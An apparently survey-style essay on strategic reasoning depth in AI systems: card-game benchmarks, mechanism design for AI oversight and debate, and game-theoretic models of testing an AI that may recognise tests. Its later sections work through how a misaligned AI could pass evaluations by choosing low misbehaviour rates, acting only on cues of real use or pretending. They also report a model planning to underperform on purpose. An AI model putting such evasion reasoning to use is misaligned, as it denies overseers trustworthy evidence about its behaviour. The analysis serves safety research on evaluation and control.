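Jia and colleagues come closest to measuring this. In their sequential games, a leader moves first and a follower sees the move and replies. Without special prompting, o1 scored highest, at 2.85, followed by Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking at 1.68, while o3-mini and DeepSeek R1 scored 0.64 and 0.52. Backward induction takes only two steps in such a game, one for the follower's reply and one for the leader's move. A score of 2.85 therefore cannot be a count of those steps, and we cannot tell from the low scores which of the two steps a model missed.

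Pechon-Elkins and Chun had models play a Prisoner's Dilemma repeated 15 times, without telling them when the game would end. The models that gave valid answers cooperated about 90% of the time until the end. This does not show a failure of backward induction, because the models knew of no last repetition to reason backwards from, and cooperating can be an equilibrium strategy if the players think the game is likely to continue.

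### Generated card games

*GENSTRAT* (Shadarevian, Ghods and colleagues, 2026), the most recent large test, replaces familiar games with new ones. Its program generates two-player zero-sum card games with hidden cards and several stages. In one game, each player receives three cards from a deck of eight and bets. The players may then peek at an opponent's card at the risk of losing a chip, bet again and draw another card, and certain hands lead to further choices before they compare cards. A model can still apply what it knows about poker, but it is unlikely to have seen the solution.

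Twelve models played more than 40,000 matches on 50 of these games. Nine played in April and May 2026, and GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 3.8 Flash joined in September. The researchers measured how much the best action in each game depended on what would happen later in the deal. The gap between the strongest and weakest models grew with this dependence, from 1.8 chips per game in the third of games where it was lowest to 5.0 chips in the third where it was highest.

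The researchers were able to compute an equilibrium for 27 games and had ten of the models play against it. The five strongest broke even, while the three weakest lost an average of 0.88 chips per deal. GPT-6 Astra chose an action with no expected loss against the equilibrium in 99.1% of its decisions. The strongest models together chose such actions in 98% of their decisions in the easiest third of games and 93% in the hardest third, although the researchers could score only two of the 16 games in the hardest third.

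These results make it hard to argue that short lookahead limits the strongest current models in games of this size. They are much weaker evidence about what the models believe about their opponents, because an equilibrium strategy in a zero-sum game guarantees the value of the game against any opponent, rational or not. Breaking even against an equilibrium opponent is easier still. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who always chooses rock breaks even on average against an opponent who randomises equally, although an opponent who noticed the pattern would win every time.

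The models tended to repeat the same choice where equilibrium play would randomise, but Shadarevian and colleagues estimate that an opponent could gain only about 0.06 chips per deal by exploiting this in the strongest models.

A larger reasoning budget raised average winnings in all four model families tested at both low and high settings. The gain ranged from 0.06 chips per game for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.53 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and only the gain for Gemini 3.1 Pro was statistically significant. The researchers also had another language model rate the written reasoning. More planning was associated with higher winnings in the games that required it, but more reasoning about the opponent was not. Each match was a single deal against an unnamed opponent, so the models could learn little about the other player.

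To test how much it helps to know the opponent's strategy, the researchers had models play against fixed programs, with and without a full description of the program's strategy. In five games they could score the results on a scale from 0 for the worst possible reply to 1 for the best. GPT-5.4 scored 0.81 without the description and 1.02 with it, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 went from 0.71 to 1.01 (values above 1 reflect luck with the cards). Llama 3.3 70B, a much weaker model, scored 0.53 either way. The two stronger models could work out an almost perfect reply once they knew the opponent's strategy, so their main obstacle was not knowing it.

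## Oversight mechanisms and the depth they require, 1992 to 2026

Whoever writes the rules of a game can decide how much reasoning its players need to do. Economists call a set of rules a mechanism if it is designed so that players who pursue their own interests will produce the result the designer wants. An auction is a mechanism, and so is a procedure in which AI systems check each other's work. If the designer's prediction relies on twenty rounds of eliminating dominated strategies and the players stop after three, the mechanism may not produce the intended result.

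### Small fines and many rounds

In *Virtual Implementation in Iteratively Undominated Strategies*, Abreu and Matsushima (1992) proved that a designer can obtain practically any result she wants through iterated elimination if there are three or more players and their preferences meet very weak conditions. "Virtual" means that the mechanism produces the intended result with a probability as close to 1 as she likes.

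In the coordination game that Katok and colleagues tested in the laboratory, the players each get 200 points if both choose b, but the designer wants them to choose a. Under the mechanism, she splits the game into T pieces and fines whoever is first to choose b.

A player who switches her first choice from b to a loses at most 200/T points, and she loses points only when the switch also saves her the fine. Any fine above 200/T therefore rules out starting with b, and each further round of elimination rules out b for the next piece by the same argument.

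| Pieces | The fine must exceed | Rounds of elimination | Order of belief in rationality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 1 | None |
| 10 | 20 | 10 | 9th |
| 100 | 2 | 100 | 99th |
| 1,000 | 0.2 | 1,000 | 999th |

The designer can make the fine as small as she likes, but a smaller fine requires more rounds of elimination. If the players complete every round, none of them pays the fine.

The general mechanism divides the choice of outcome similarly. Each player reports all the players' preferences many times, each report settles a small part of the outcome, and a player who is first to depart from an initial set of reports pays a fine. A small lottery rewards honesty in the initial reports, which is why the designer gets her result only with probability close to 1.

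*A Note on Abreu-Matsushima Mechanisms* (Glazer and Rosenthal, 1992) objected to the number of rounds. According to *Abreu–Matsushima Mechanisms* (Sefton and Yavaş, 1996), both sides discussed a coordination game of this kind with 100 pieces. Glazer and Rosenthal suspected that players would abandon iterated dominance and choose the focal point, the outcome everyone expects, which here is both players choosing b.

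Abreu and Matsushima answered that their "gut instinct" was that the mechanism would "not fare poorly", and they defended its logic in *A response to Glazer and Rosenthal* (1992). The known paradoxes about common knowledge of rationality arise only when a player sees a move that no rational opponent would have made, which cannot happen in their mechanism because everyone chooses at the same time.

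This reply answers the logical objection but not the behavioural one. When Sefton and Yavaş held the fine fixed and raised the number of pieces from four to eight and twelve, subjects still complied for only about three or four pieces before switching.

Some designs avoid long chains of elimination. Arya, Glover and Young (1995), in *Virtual Implementation in Separable Bayesian Environments Using Simple Mechanisms*, found conditions under which two rounds of strict dominance are enough, even though the players have private information. Each player's set of possible messages also stays small, however closely the designer wants to approximate her goal. Abreu and Matsushima's *Exact Implementation* (1994) uses weak dominance instead, so that a designer with three or more fully informed players can obtain her result exactly, again with arbitrarily small fines.

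A designer who trains AI systems may have no reason to keep fines small. Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026), in *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*, observe that rewards for AI agents can be unbounded and need not cost any money. If the agents respond to those rewards, the designer could leave the coordination game undivided, set the fine above 200 and rely on a single round of elimination.

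### Rules that need little reasoning

Even one round of elimination can be hard. In a sealed-bid second-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. For a bidder who values a painting at $70, bidding $70 weakly dominates every other bid. But to see this, she has to compare bids separately for each amount the others might bid.

In 2017 Shengwu Li proposed a stricter standard, obvious strategy-proofness. A mechanism meets it if every player has an obviously dominant plan. A plan is obviously dominant if, at every point where it first prescribes a different move from any other plan, its worst possible result from there is at least as good as the other plan's best possible result.

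The sealed-bid auction fails this test because bidding $70 gains the bidder nothing at worst, while bidding $80 could win the painting for $10, a gain of $60. An ascending auction passes. At a price of $40, she gets nothing by quitting and can't do worse by staying in and planning to quit at $70. At $70, quitting gives her nothing and staying in can't give her more. One round of elimination is enough in both auctions, so the number of rounds does not capture the difference between them.

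An obviously dominant strategy can still require a player to look very far ahead. If White can force a win in chess, a winning plan is obviously dominant, because its worst result is a win and no other plan can do better. Marek Pycia and Peter Troyan addressed this in 2023 by limiting how far ahead a player has to plan. Under one-step simplicity, she plans only her current move and her next one. The worst result that could follow from this plan must be at least as good as the best result that could follow from any other current move.

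The ascending auction meets this standard too. At $40 the bidder can plan to stay in now and quit at $41, and this plan cannot lose her money. In chess, a plan for two moves usually guarantees nothing, because White could still blunder afterwards.

In 2019, Tilman Börgers and Jiangtao Li proposed a standard that limits the beliefs a player needs rather than how far ahead she must look. They call a mechanism strategically simple if each player can choose well using only her beliefs about the others' preferences and her certainty that the others are rational, without considering what they believe about her.

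For example, a seller with a cost of $30 names one price in whole dollars, which the buyer accepts or refuses. She thinks he is equally likely to value the item at $49.50 or $79.50. A price of $49 earns her $19 for certain, and a price of $79 earns her $49 half the time, or $24.50 on average, so she asks for $79. She needs to believe that the buyer will accept any price below his valuation, but she doesn't need to consider what he believes about her. If both instead named prices at the same time and traded at the average, his best bid would depend on what he expected her to ask.

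These designs make quite different demands.

| Design | Rounds | Order of belief | Lookahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten pieces and a fine | 10 | 9th | None |
| Sealed-bid second-price auction | 1 | None | None |
| Ascending auction | 1 | None | The next price |
| Single price offer, valuation known | 2 | 1st | The buyer's reply |
| Chess, if White can force a win | 1 | None | To the end of the game |

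### A weak monitor for a strong system

Bergemann and colleagues construct an oversight mechanism that needs only a first-order belief. A strong AI system, the actor, chooses an action. A human wants the action to match the state of the world, a number between 0 and 1, but the actor prefers to overshoot by a bias b. A weaker AI system, the monitor, can detect b but not the state, and it has its own bias.

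The human lets the monitor pick the actor's reward from a menu. If the monitor reports a bias of 0.2, for instance, the actor loses 0.4 per unit of action, which cancels a bias of exactly 0.2. Each reward on the menu also makes two extreme actions tempting to an actor whose bias the monitor has misreported.

Suppose the actor's bias is 0.3, the monitor's is 0.1, all states are equally likely, and the higher extreme action is 1.8. Losses are the square of the distance from the preferred action. If the monitor reports 0.3, the actor matches the state and the monitor loses 0.1² = 0.01. Reporting 0.2 instead would raise the monitor's average loss to about 0.056. The actor would then overshoot the state by 0.1, as the monitor prefers, except when the state is above 0.9, where the actor would jump to 1.8.

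Honest reporting is the monitor's only optimal choice for any bias up to a certain limit, which the human has to know in advance. The actor doesn't need to believe anything about the monitor, but the monitor has to believe that the actor will pursue its reward even if that means taking an extreme action. A monitor that doubted this would go back to reporting 0.2.

### Debate and the number of rounds

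In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed AI debate as a way for people to supervise systems that know more than they do. Two AI systems take turns arguing about a question, and a human judge reads the exchange and picks the winner. According to *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026), each debater can zoom in on a flaw in its opponent's argument until the dispute concerns something simple enough for a person to check.

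Ewerhart's bound of n − 1 rounds applies to some forms of debate, though this is an inference from his theorem, not a result from the debate literature. Suppose the debaters make a limited number of statements of limited length, each sees everything said so far, and each wants only to win. Suppose also that the judge is fixed and predictable, so the debaters know which transcripts would win. The debate is then a finite, strictly competitive game of perfect information with two outcomes, so one round of elimination solves it, however many statements it contains.

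As in Hex, one debater can force a win, and the round of elimination deletes all of that debater's plans that can lose. That debater doesn't have to believe its opponent is rational, but may have to look ahead to the last statement.

More detailed verdicts raise the maximum number of rounds needed. If the judge can also declare a draw, there are three outcomes and at most two rounds are needed. If the judge awards the first debater a whole number of points from 0 to 100 and gives the second the rest, there are 101 outcomes and the bound rises to 100. Østerdal's refinement often lowers this bound. If the first debater can secure 95 points and no more, only five scores are better for it, so eleven rounds are enough. If it can secure all 100, one round is enough.

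A judge whose verdict is partly random has the same effect as a points system, because the debaters then care about their probability of winning and each probability counts as a separate outcome.

The theorem does not show whether the honest debater wins. A single round of elimination leaves the plans that persuade the judge, and if the judge has a weakness, those plans may exploit it. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) met this problem in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, where they trained models with feedback from an AI judge. In preliminary experiments, the critic soon dominated the game by writing at length, because the judge favoured long answers. Limits of up to 150 words stopped this but left the critic less room to explain subtle errors.

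### Where the bound stops applying

Debate no longer has perfect information if both debaters commit to their opening answers at the same time. Suppose a question has three possible answers, X, Y and Z, and a debater can persuade the judge of X over Y, of Y over Z, and of Z over X. Identical answers lead to a draw. As in rock-paper-scissors, every answer is the best reply to another, so elimination may remove bad arguments but none of the answers. If the debaters answered in turn, the second could always choose the winning answer, and one round of elimination would solve the game.

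Private information causes a similar problem. If a debater knows of a document its opponent has never seen, the debate is closer to poker than to chess. Private reasoning doesn't cause this problem as long as both debaters know the same facts and see the same statements.

The bound also fails if the debaters share an interest, or if a third player joins, such as a judge with its own goals. *Rational Alignments of Superintelligences via Debates* (Sornwanee, 2026) analyses a debate in which any number of AI systems, all of which know the truth, answer a question with two possible answers. They answer one after another, and each sees the earlier answers.

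If the debaters disagree, each presents evidence for its own answer. The judge adds up the evidence as if the debaters had not selected it. After enough evidence, the judge picks the answer that more debaters support. Evidence for the truth is slightly stronger, so the truth wins ties. One debater, drawn at random from those who gave the chosen answer, receives a reward of 1. Each debater also slightly prefers the judge to be wrong.

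With two debaters, both tell the truth. If the first tells the truth, the second would give up its half chance of the reward by lying, so it agrees and they tie. If the first lies, the second wins the whole reward by telling the truth. The first debater foresees this and doesn't lie.

With three debaters, all of them lie. If the first two disagree, the third can give either answer a majority and has a one-in-two chance of the reward either way, so it follows its slight preference for lying. The second debater can therefore respond to a truthful first answer by lying, which gives it a one-in-two chance instead of the one-in-three chance it would get by agreeing. The first debater would then get nothing for telling the truth, so it lies too, and the others join it.

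Sornwanee proves that this pattern continues for any number of debaters, who tell the truth when their number is even and lie when it is odd. The pattern reverses if the truth is slightly harder to support and the debaters slightly prefer the judge to be right.

The three-debater game takes two rounds of elimination. The first determines how the third debater responds, and the second eliminates truthful answers by the other two. Yet the prediction depends heavily on the second debater's belief about the third. After a truthful first answer, the second debater gains by lying only if it believes the probability that the third will also lie is above about two-thirds. The third, however, has almost nothing to gain by lying. Sornwanee assumes subgame perfect equilibrium, arguing that it does not require complex reasoning from a superintelligence.

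### The work of finding a flaw

In a win-or-lose debate between two systems, one round of eliminating dominated strategies leaves one debater with only winning strategies. The obstacle is the computation needed to find one.

Irving, Christiano and Amodei showed that with optimal play, debate can settle every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with memory that grows only polynomially with problem size. Li and colleagues point out that this result requires the second debater to identify which of its opponent's sub-claims is false. Finding the false sub-claim may be far harder than making up the sub-claims.

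In 2020, Beth Barnes described the resulting difficulty as the problem of obfuscated arguments. A dishonest debater might present a hundred steps, all of which must be correct for the conclusion to hold, and hide one mistake among them. An opponent who knows the conclusion is wrong, but not which step is, has a one in a hundred chance of challenging the flawed one.

In 2023 Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras designed doubly-efficient debate. One debater sets out a computation step by step, the other points to a step it considers wrong, and the judge checks that step. The honest debater's work grows only polynomially with the length of the computation, even if its opponent has far more computing power. Li and colleagues say the method covers a more limited class of problems. If a claim splits into q sub-claims at each of d levels, the judge needs to answer only one question,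 but the computing time still grows like qᵈ.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), by the same three researchers, then removed the need to find the flaw. A prover splits a claim into sub-claims, and an estimator states how likely each of them is to be true. The prover has to challenge those estimates. An honest prover can always win if it can solve the sub-claims and has a stable argument, meaning one that small errors in the sub-claims don't overturn. An honest estimator wins on average against a dishonest prover with a comparable amount of computation. However, the prover also loses with true claims for which it has only unstable arguments.

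This guarantee also has a strategic drawback. Li and colleagues explain that the estimator has a winning strategy against each dishonest prover, but that strategy may depend on what the prover does. The estimator therefore has to adapt to its opponent, for example through training.

Their own protocol makes honest play a dominant strategy for both debaters, so neither has to form beliefs about the other. The first debater, Alice, splits her claim into sub-claims and says which are true. The second, Bob, wins at once if he can show that her argument is too sensitive to errors. Otherwise he picks a sub-claim at random, with probabilities he calculates from the structure of the argument, and the debate continues on that sub-claim. A human judges the last sub-claim.

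Suppose Alice's claim is true if most of 99 published papers support it, and she says 66 do. If the claim is false, at least 17 of the 66 must be false too, so Bob has about a one in four chance of picking a false one. If she had said only 50 papers support it, one error would be enough to overturn the result, and his chance could be as low as one in fifty. Li and colleagues measure this with fractional block sensitivity, ρ, which is about 4 in the first case and 50 in the second. Alice loses if ρ exceeds a limit fixed in advance.

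If ρ is at most 4 at each of five levels, Bob has at least a 1 in 4⁵, or 1 in 1,024, chance of catching a false claim. About 4,700 repetitions raise this to 99%. Checking every sub-claim at the bottom level would take 99⁵ human judgments, more than nine billion.

Bob's random choice shows why counting rounds is a poor guide here. If he knew which sub-claims were false, he would pick a false one at every level and win the first time. One round of elimination deletes every plan that lets a false claim through, including any that sometimes picks a true sub-claim when a false one is available. Bob picks at random because he cannot compute that round.

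Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do much better if it treats human judgment as a black box that only answers questions. If ρ is 4 at each of five levels and the questions at the bottom are all different, a checker that is right 99% of the time needs at least about 1,000 human judgments. It is still unknown whether a protocol could avoid this limit by using Bob's own ability to solve problems, or some known structure in human judgment.

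The proofs also assume that the final human judgments are correct and that an honest debater can find an argument that isn't too sensitive. They do not show how many real questions have such arguments. Even when a dominant strategy exists, training may not find it.

### Other limits on reasoning

Most of this work models a debater's limits as limits on computing time. *Economic Theory and Game Theory*, a research agenda from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), includes the question of whether other models of bounded rationality would give debate different equilibria. It also suggests that subgame perfect equilibrium may be too narrow for AI systems that can credibly commit to future actions.

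Recent work comes close to answering the first question but does not answer it. In Sornwanee's model, only the judge has limited rationality, and the debaters reason perfectly. Li and colleagues limit computation. Bergemann and colleagues, whose work AISI helped to fund, allow agents to hold beliefs of every order as a benchmark. They write that nobody knows whether present AI agents have sophisticated higher-order beliefs. They would like mechanisms that require little strategic reasoning, but they leave defining simplicity for AI agents to future work.

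The elimination results suggest that the effect of limited depth depends on which kind of depth is limited. In a win-or-lose debate where debaters take turns making public statements, a debater that can complete one round of elimination gains nothing from a second, so a level-k style limit on reasoning about the opponent need not change who wins. A limit on lookahead can change who wins, because an honest debater that examines only the next ten statements cannot distinguish a reply that will expose a flaw at statement 30 from one that never will. With three debaters answering in turn, a limit on reasoning about the other debaters also matters, since a second debater that cannot predict the third has less reason to lie.

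## Testing an AI system that may anticipate the test, 2024 to 2026

Developers test an AI system before release because they expect it to behave much the same way afterwards. That expectation can fail if the system recognises the test and works out what the evaluator will do with the result. A system with aims of its own might then behave well until release and badly after it. The strength of a pass as evidence of later behaviour therefore depends partly on how many steps of this reasoning the system completes.

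### An evaluation game in four rounds

The following game is an illustration with invented numbers. An AI is equally likely to be aligned or misaligned, and the evaluator cannot see which. The AI first takes a test, which it recognises as a test, and passes by behaving well or fails by misbehaving. The evaluator sees the result and decides whether to deploy the AI. Her payoff is 1 if she deploys it and it behaves well, -3 if she deploys it and it misbehaves, and 0 if she doesn't deploy it.

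An aligned AI always behaves well. A misaligned AI gets 1 if it misbehaves in use and 0 otherwise. The table lists the evaluator's average payoff across both kinds of AI, followed by the misaligned AI's payoff.

| | Passes, then behaves well | Passes, then misbehaves | Fails, then behaves well | Fails, then misbehaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Always deploys** | 1, 0 | −1, 1 | 1, 0 | −1, 1 |
| **Deploys only after a pass** | 1, 0 | −1, 1 | ½, 0 | ½, 0 |
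| **Deploys only after a fail** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | ½, 0 | −1½, 1 |
| **Never deploys** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

In round one, the misaligned AI deletes both plans in which it behaves well after deployment, since misbehaving then is never worse for it and sometimes better. The evaluator can't delete any plans yet, because even deploying after a failed test would be worthwhile if a misaligned AI then behaved well.

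In round two, the evaluator deletes both plans that deploy an AI after a fail, because only a misaligned AI fails and she now knows that it would misbehave in use. In round three, the misaligned AI deletes its plan to fail, because passing can still lead to deployment and failing no longer can.

Both kinds of AI now pass, so an AI that passes is as likely to be misaligned as it was before the test. The evaluator's average payoff from deploying it is 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 3 = −1. In round four she therefore eliminates her plan to deploy after a pass, and she deploys no AI.

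The evaluator needs a third-order belief in rationality for the last step. A misaligned AI needs only a second-order one, and during the test it has to look two moves ahead, to her decision and to its own later behaviour. (Ewerhart's bound does not cover this game, because the evaluator lacks information that the AI has and their interests are not strictly opposed.)

An evaluator who stops eliminating strategies too early can lose a lot. Suppose she thinks a misaligned AI would pass only 10% of the time. She then expects 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 0.1 × 3 = 0.35 from deploying after a pass. When the AI passes, she puts the chance that it is misaligned at 9%. But if every misaligned AI passes, the true chance is 50% and her average payoff is −1. She makes the mistake of deploying whenever she puts a misaligned AI's pass rate below one in three.

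If the initial chance of misalignment were below one in four, the evaluator would deploy the AI without a test, and testing it first would still not help her. Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen prove a general version of this result in *Imperfect Recall and AI Delegation* (2024). If the AI remembers everything that has happened and the evaluator cannot commit herself to a rule, no number of tests, whether fixed or random, gives her a higher payoff than deciding without them.

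### Announcing a rule in advance

Suppose the evaluator instead announces a binding rule that she will deploy any AI that passes. The misaligned AI no longer has to work out what she will do after a pass or a fail. As Chen and colleagues note, an agent that responds to a fixed policy faces a decision problem rather than a game. One round of elimination leaves it with the plan to pass and then misbehave. It still has to look two moves ahead and trust that the rule will stand, but it needs no belief about the evaluator's rationality.

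An AI's shallow reasoning about others might protect testers, but much of that protection is lost when the AI can read the rule they will apply. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) reproduces an example from Anthropic's model Claude 3.7. The test's documentation stated that a high score in biology would prevent deployment. In its written reasoning, the model first planned to give some wrong answers to stay below the 50% threshold. It then suspected that the test was really checking whether it would do this, and submitted correct answers.

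Binding rules can also help the evaluator by letting her randomize credibly. Chen and colleagues consider an AI that remembers its past but doesn't know how many tests it will face. Suppose the evaluator draws this number at random from 0 to 99 and deploys the AI once it has passed that many tests, and that a misaligned AI would rather not be deployed than be deployed and behave well. If it waits, it may mistake real use for a test and behave well, so its best plan is to misbehave at once, and the evaluator catches it 99 times out of 100.

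Under the remaining draw, the evaluator must deploy the AI untested. If she thinks the AI is probably misaligned, she would rather break her word. An AI that foresees this knows that its first task must be a test, so it behaves well there and plans to misbehave on the second. The evaluator then learns nothing from the first task, so she doesn't want to deploy the AI on the second either. The scheme unravels one task at a time, much as cooperation does in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Completing the argument takes at least one step for each possible number of tests, so players who stop after three or four steps would not finish it.

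### Tests that look like real use

The evaluator can do better if the AI cannot tell a test from real use. She can start each run from the same stored state, so that the AI doesn't remember earlier runs, and make test tasks and real tasks look alike. Game theorists call such forgetting imperfect recall. *Conditional Recall* (2025) says that classical game theory instead assumes that players remember all their past actions and observations. It adds that a program could keep hidden copies of what it is supposed to forget.

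The theorems about rounds don't cover games with imperfect recall. For example, suppose the four-round game still has one test, but the AI can't distinguish it from use. Elimination compares plans that name one move for each situation a player can recognise. The AI now recognises only one situation, so it can plan only to behave well every time or to misbehave every time.

For a misaligned AI, always misbehaving weakly dominates always behaving well, because it gives the AI a higher payoff if the evaluator deploys an AI that has failed, and otherwise both plans give it nothing. The first round of elimination removes the plan to always behave well, and in the second the evaluator chooses to deploy only an AI that passes. She expects every misaligned AI to fail, which would give her an average payoff of ½.

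That prediction is wrong because the AI has a better option that the table leaves out. If it chooses at random each time, with equal chances, it passes the test and then misbehaves in use with probability ½ × ½ = ¼. Against this evaluator, it gains nothing from either fixed plan or from a single random choice between them. Harold Kuhn proved in 1953 that in games with perfect recall, a player who randomises move by move can achieve nothing more than by choosing one complete plan at random. Chen and colleagues point out that this equivalence fails under imperfect recall, and that even a Nash equilibrium in move-by-move randomisation may not exist. Backward induction has no obvious starting point, since the AI cannot treat its last move differently from its first.

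The evaluator's average payoff against the randomising AI is ¼, which is less than elimination predicts but more than the 0 she gets when the AI recognises the test.

### A thousand tests of a coding assistant

In a larger example from Kovařík and colleagues, a company runs a coding assistant on 1,000 tests and, if it finds no deliberate security flaw, uses the assistant 10,000 times. The assistant has a 50% chance of being misaligned. A simple safety argument starts from the assumption that a misaligned assistant inserts a flaw in 1% of its tasks, whatever the circumstances. Such an assistant would pass all the tests with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, so the odds that an assistant that passes is misaligned are below 1 in 20,000.

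If the misaligned assistant chooses its rate of misbehaviour p strategically, the result changes. Suppose it can't tell tests from use, and values only the flaws it inserts in use. It then maximises

(1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰ × 10,000p,

which is the probability of passing every test times the number of flaws it can expect to insert afterwards. The best rate is 1/1,001. At that rate, about 37% of misaligned assistants get through, and each inserts about 10 flaws on average. An assistant with a clean record is still misaligned with a probability of about 27%.

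Running ten times as many tests would hardly change the 37%, because the assistant would misbehave a tenth as often. The number of flaws from each misaligned assistant in use would fall to about one. In this model, extra tests catch few additional misaligned assistants and mostly reduce how often the ones that pass misbehave.

The 37% also depends on how much the assistant values writing secure code, which the model sets at exactly zero. If the assistant valued each secure piece of code even a thousandth as much as a flaw, it would never insert a flaw. If it disliked writing secure code as much as it liked inserting flaws, it would insert flaws about half the time and almost certainly fail. Both cases involve the same depth of reasoning as the original.

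### Occasional signs of being in use

The protection can disappear if the assistant sometimes notices that it is in real use. Kovařík and colleagues discuss a model from Chen and colleagues' paper in which each task contains either no clue about whether it is a test or a conclusive one. The assistant always behaves well when the clue shows a test and always misbehaves when it shows real use, so the difficult choice is what to do when there is no clue.

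Suppose that tests never contain clues, but one real task in a thousand does. According to the formula Chen and colleagues derive, the assistant's best plan is then to behave well unless it sees a clue. It passes all 1,000 tests and still inserts about 10 flaws in 10,000 uses. The share of misaligned assistants that pass rises from 37% to 100%. More tests would not lower this share, because the assistant never misbehaves without evidence that it is in use.

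Adding tests does help when the clues are in the tests. Suppose that all but one in 10,000 tests contain a clue that they are tests, and that real tasks contain no clues. A task without a clue is then probably real, so a misaligned assistant misbehaves whenever it sees no clue. About 90% of misaligned assistants would pass 1,000 tests, but only about 37% would pass 10,000.

Chen and colleagues also prove a more encouraging result for evaluators who can commit to a rule. If everything the AI might observe in use also appears in the tests with at least some minimum frequency, enough tests will catch almost every misaligned AI, again assuming that such an AI would rather not be deployed than behave well. The clues about whether the AI is being tested can be quite informative, as long as none is conclusive. A single cue that occurs only in real use can therefore matter more to an evaluator than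 how well the AI distinguishes tests from real use on average.

In all these models, the evaluator notices misbehaviour when it happens. Kovařík and colleagues add an option to "pretend", in which a misaligned AI pursues its aims as far as it can without risking detection. A misaligned AI with this option would never truly comply, and more tests would not reveal that it was pretending.

### Evidence that models recognise tests

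*Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (2026) also treats testing as a problem of this kind, and says that it depends on the AI being unable to tell simulation from reality. That assumption is doubtful for current language models.

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 12 models could tell transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use, using 413 of the former and 333 of the latter. The score is the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one, so guessing would give 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of the three commercial developers scored higher than its predecessors.

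These scores measure what a model can do when asked, which may be more than it does unprompted. They also depend on the model answering honestly, which nobody has tested. The choice of transcripts also affects the scores. Every model that Li and colleagues examined for this effect rated transcripts written by Claude Opus 4.5 as the most like real use, and which model wrote a transcript accounted for 11% of the variation in the ratings.

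Researchers can examine a model's internal activity instead of asking it whether it recognizes a test. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that a simple classifier trained on this activity could separate test prompts from real ones for all six models. This shows that the information is present in the models, but not that they use it. The paper also mentions an outside evaluator that declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model so often said that it was being tested.

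According to the summary of Hobbhahn's talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (2025), covert harmful behaviour became more common when researchers removed a model's awareness of being tested, and less common when they added it. If so, good results in a test that a model recognises overstate how well it would behave elsewhere.

An AI that recognises a test knows its position in the game tree. To get through round three of the evaluation game, it must also consider what the evaluator will do with the result. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, studied reasoning closer to this. They found that OpenAI's o3 and later models increasingly reasoned about rewards, grading and oversight during some training meant to improve their capabilities. The increase appeared in alignment tests, capability tests and games.

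Schoen and Nitishinskaya say that such reasoning does no harm in itself. An essay on the forum LessWrong, *models may behave differently in graded episodes a tirade*, questions whether their published transcripts show it at all. Even a clear case would not establish a high order of belief, because a model can reason about what a grader will check without reasoning about what the grader believes about the model. It would not establish misaligned aims either, because a model trying to do a task well also has reason to find out how someone will judge the work.

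### Assuming unlimited depth

AISI's research agenda lists three ways to predict how powerful AI systems will behave: extrapolate from current models, or calculate optimal play with either unlimited or limited computation. AISI considers some combination of these the best available guess. Anyone defending a particular test must still decide which errors about depth would leave the safety argument intact.

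Kovařík and colleagues want evaluators to design tests that would work even if the system adjusts its behaviour strategically. They would make an exception only if there is compelling evidence that the system can't do this and that nothing else, such as selection during training, could make it act as if it did.

In the coding example, this assumption gives a true upper limit on average damage. The misaligned assistant's payoff is the number of flaws it inserts in use, so its best plan also causes the most damage, an average of about 3.7 flaws for each misaligned assistant tested. Any mistake in choosing its rate of misbehaviour lowers that average. At the naive rate of 1%, for instance, an assistant that passed would insert 100 flaws, but so few would pass that the average is about 0.004.

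However, an AI that reasons less deeply can be more dangerous. Suppose the evaluator inspects one in five of a deployed AI's actions and shuts it down if she finds misbehaviour. If misbehaving gives the AI a utility of 1 and a shutdown reduces its utility by 10, the expected utility of misbehaving is 1 − 0.2 × 10 = −1. An AI that works this out behaves well, but one that doesn't connect its action with the inspection misbehaves. A safety argument based on penalties therefore fails if the system reasons less deeply than the evaluator assumed. The oversight mechanism of Bergemann and colleagues has a similar weakness, because its monitor reports honestly only if it expects the other system to respond to rewards.

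Penalties can also fail against a system that reasons more deeply than assumed. If shutting the AI down would be worse for the evaluator than tolerating some misbehaviour, a sophisticated AI may conclude that she won't do it. Chen and colleagues find the same problem in tests. Suppose the evaluation game had nine tests that the AI couldn't tell from use, and the evaluator deployed it only if it passed all nine. The AI would do best to misbehave one time in ten. Even an AI that had failed would then be worth 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 3 = 0.6 to the evaluator, so she would be tempted to deploy it anyway. An AI that foresaw this would have no reason to hold back. With three tests, the AI does best to misbehave one time in four. A failed AI is then worth 0.75 × 1 − 0.25 × 3 = 0 to the evaluator, so she can keep to the rule without a binding commitment. She can gain more by using more tests, but only if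 she makes such a commitment.

### Assuming the measured depth

A misaligned AI has to perform only three rounds of elimination in the evaluation game, or one if the evaluator announces a binding rule. A developer might argue that a model which usually plays at levels 2 to 4 in guessing games cannot carry out a long chain of strategic reasoning, but that limit would offer little protection here even if the measured depth were exact.

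The measurements also provide stronger evidence that a system can reason to a certain depth than that it can't reason further. A model may stop early because it expects its opponent to stop early. A model capable of strategic reasoning may also recognise the test and underperform on purpose. Kovařík and colleagues note that when an AI can distinguish tests from real use, tests can still establish a minimum level of capability but not a maximum.

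Measured depth is more useful for some safety arguments than for others. An argument based on penalties works only if the system understands them, so evidence that the system reasons to at least a certain depth supports the argument. If the argument is instead that a misaligned system would fail the test because it can't anticipate the evaluator, it requires evidence of a maximum depth, which is much harder to establish.

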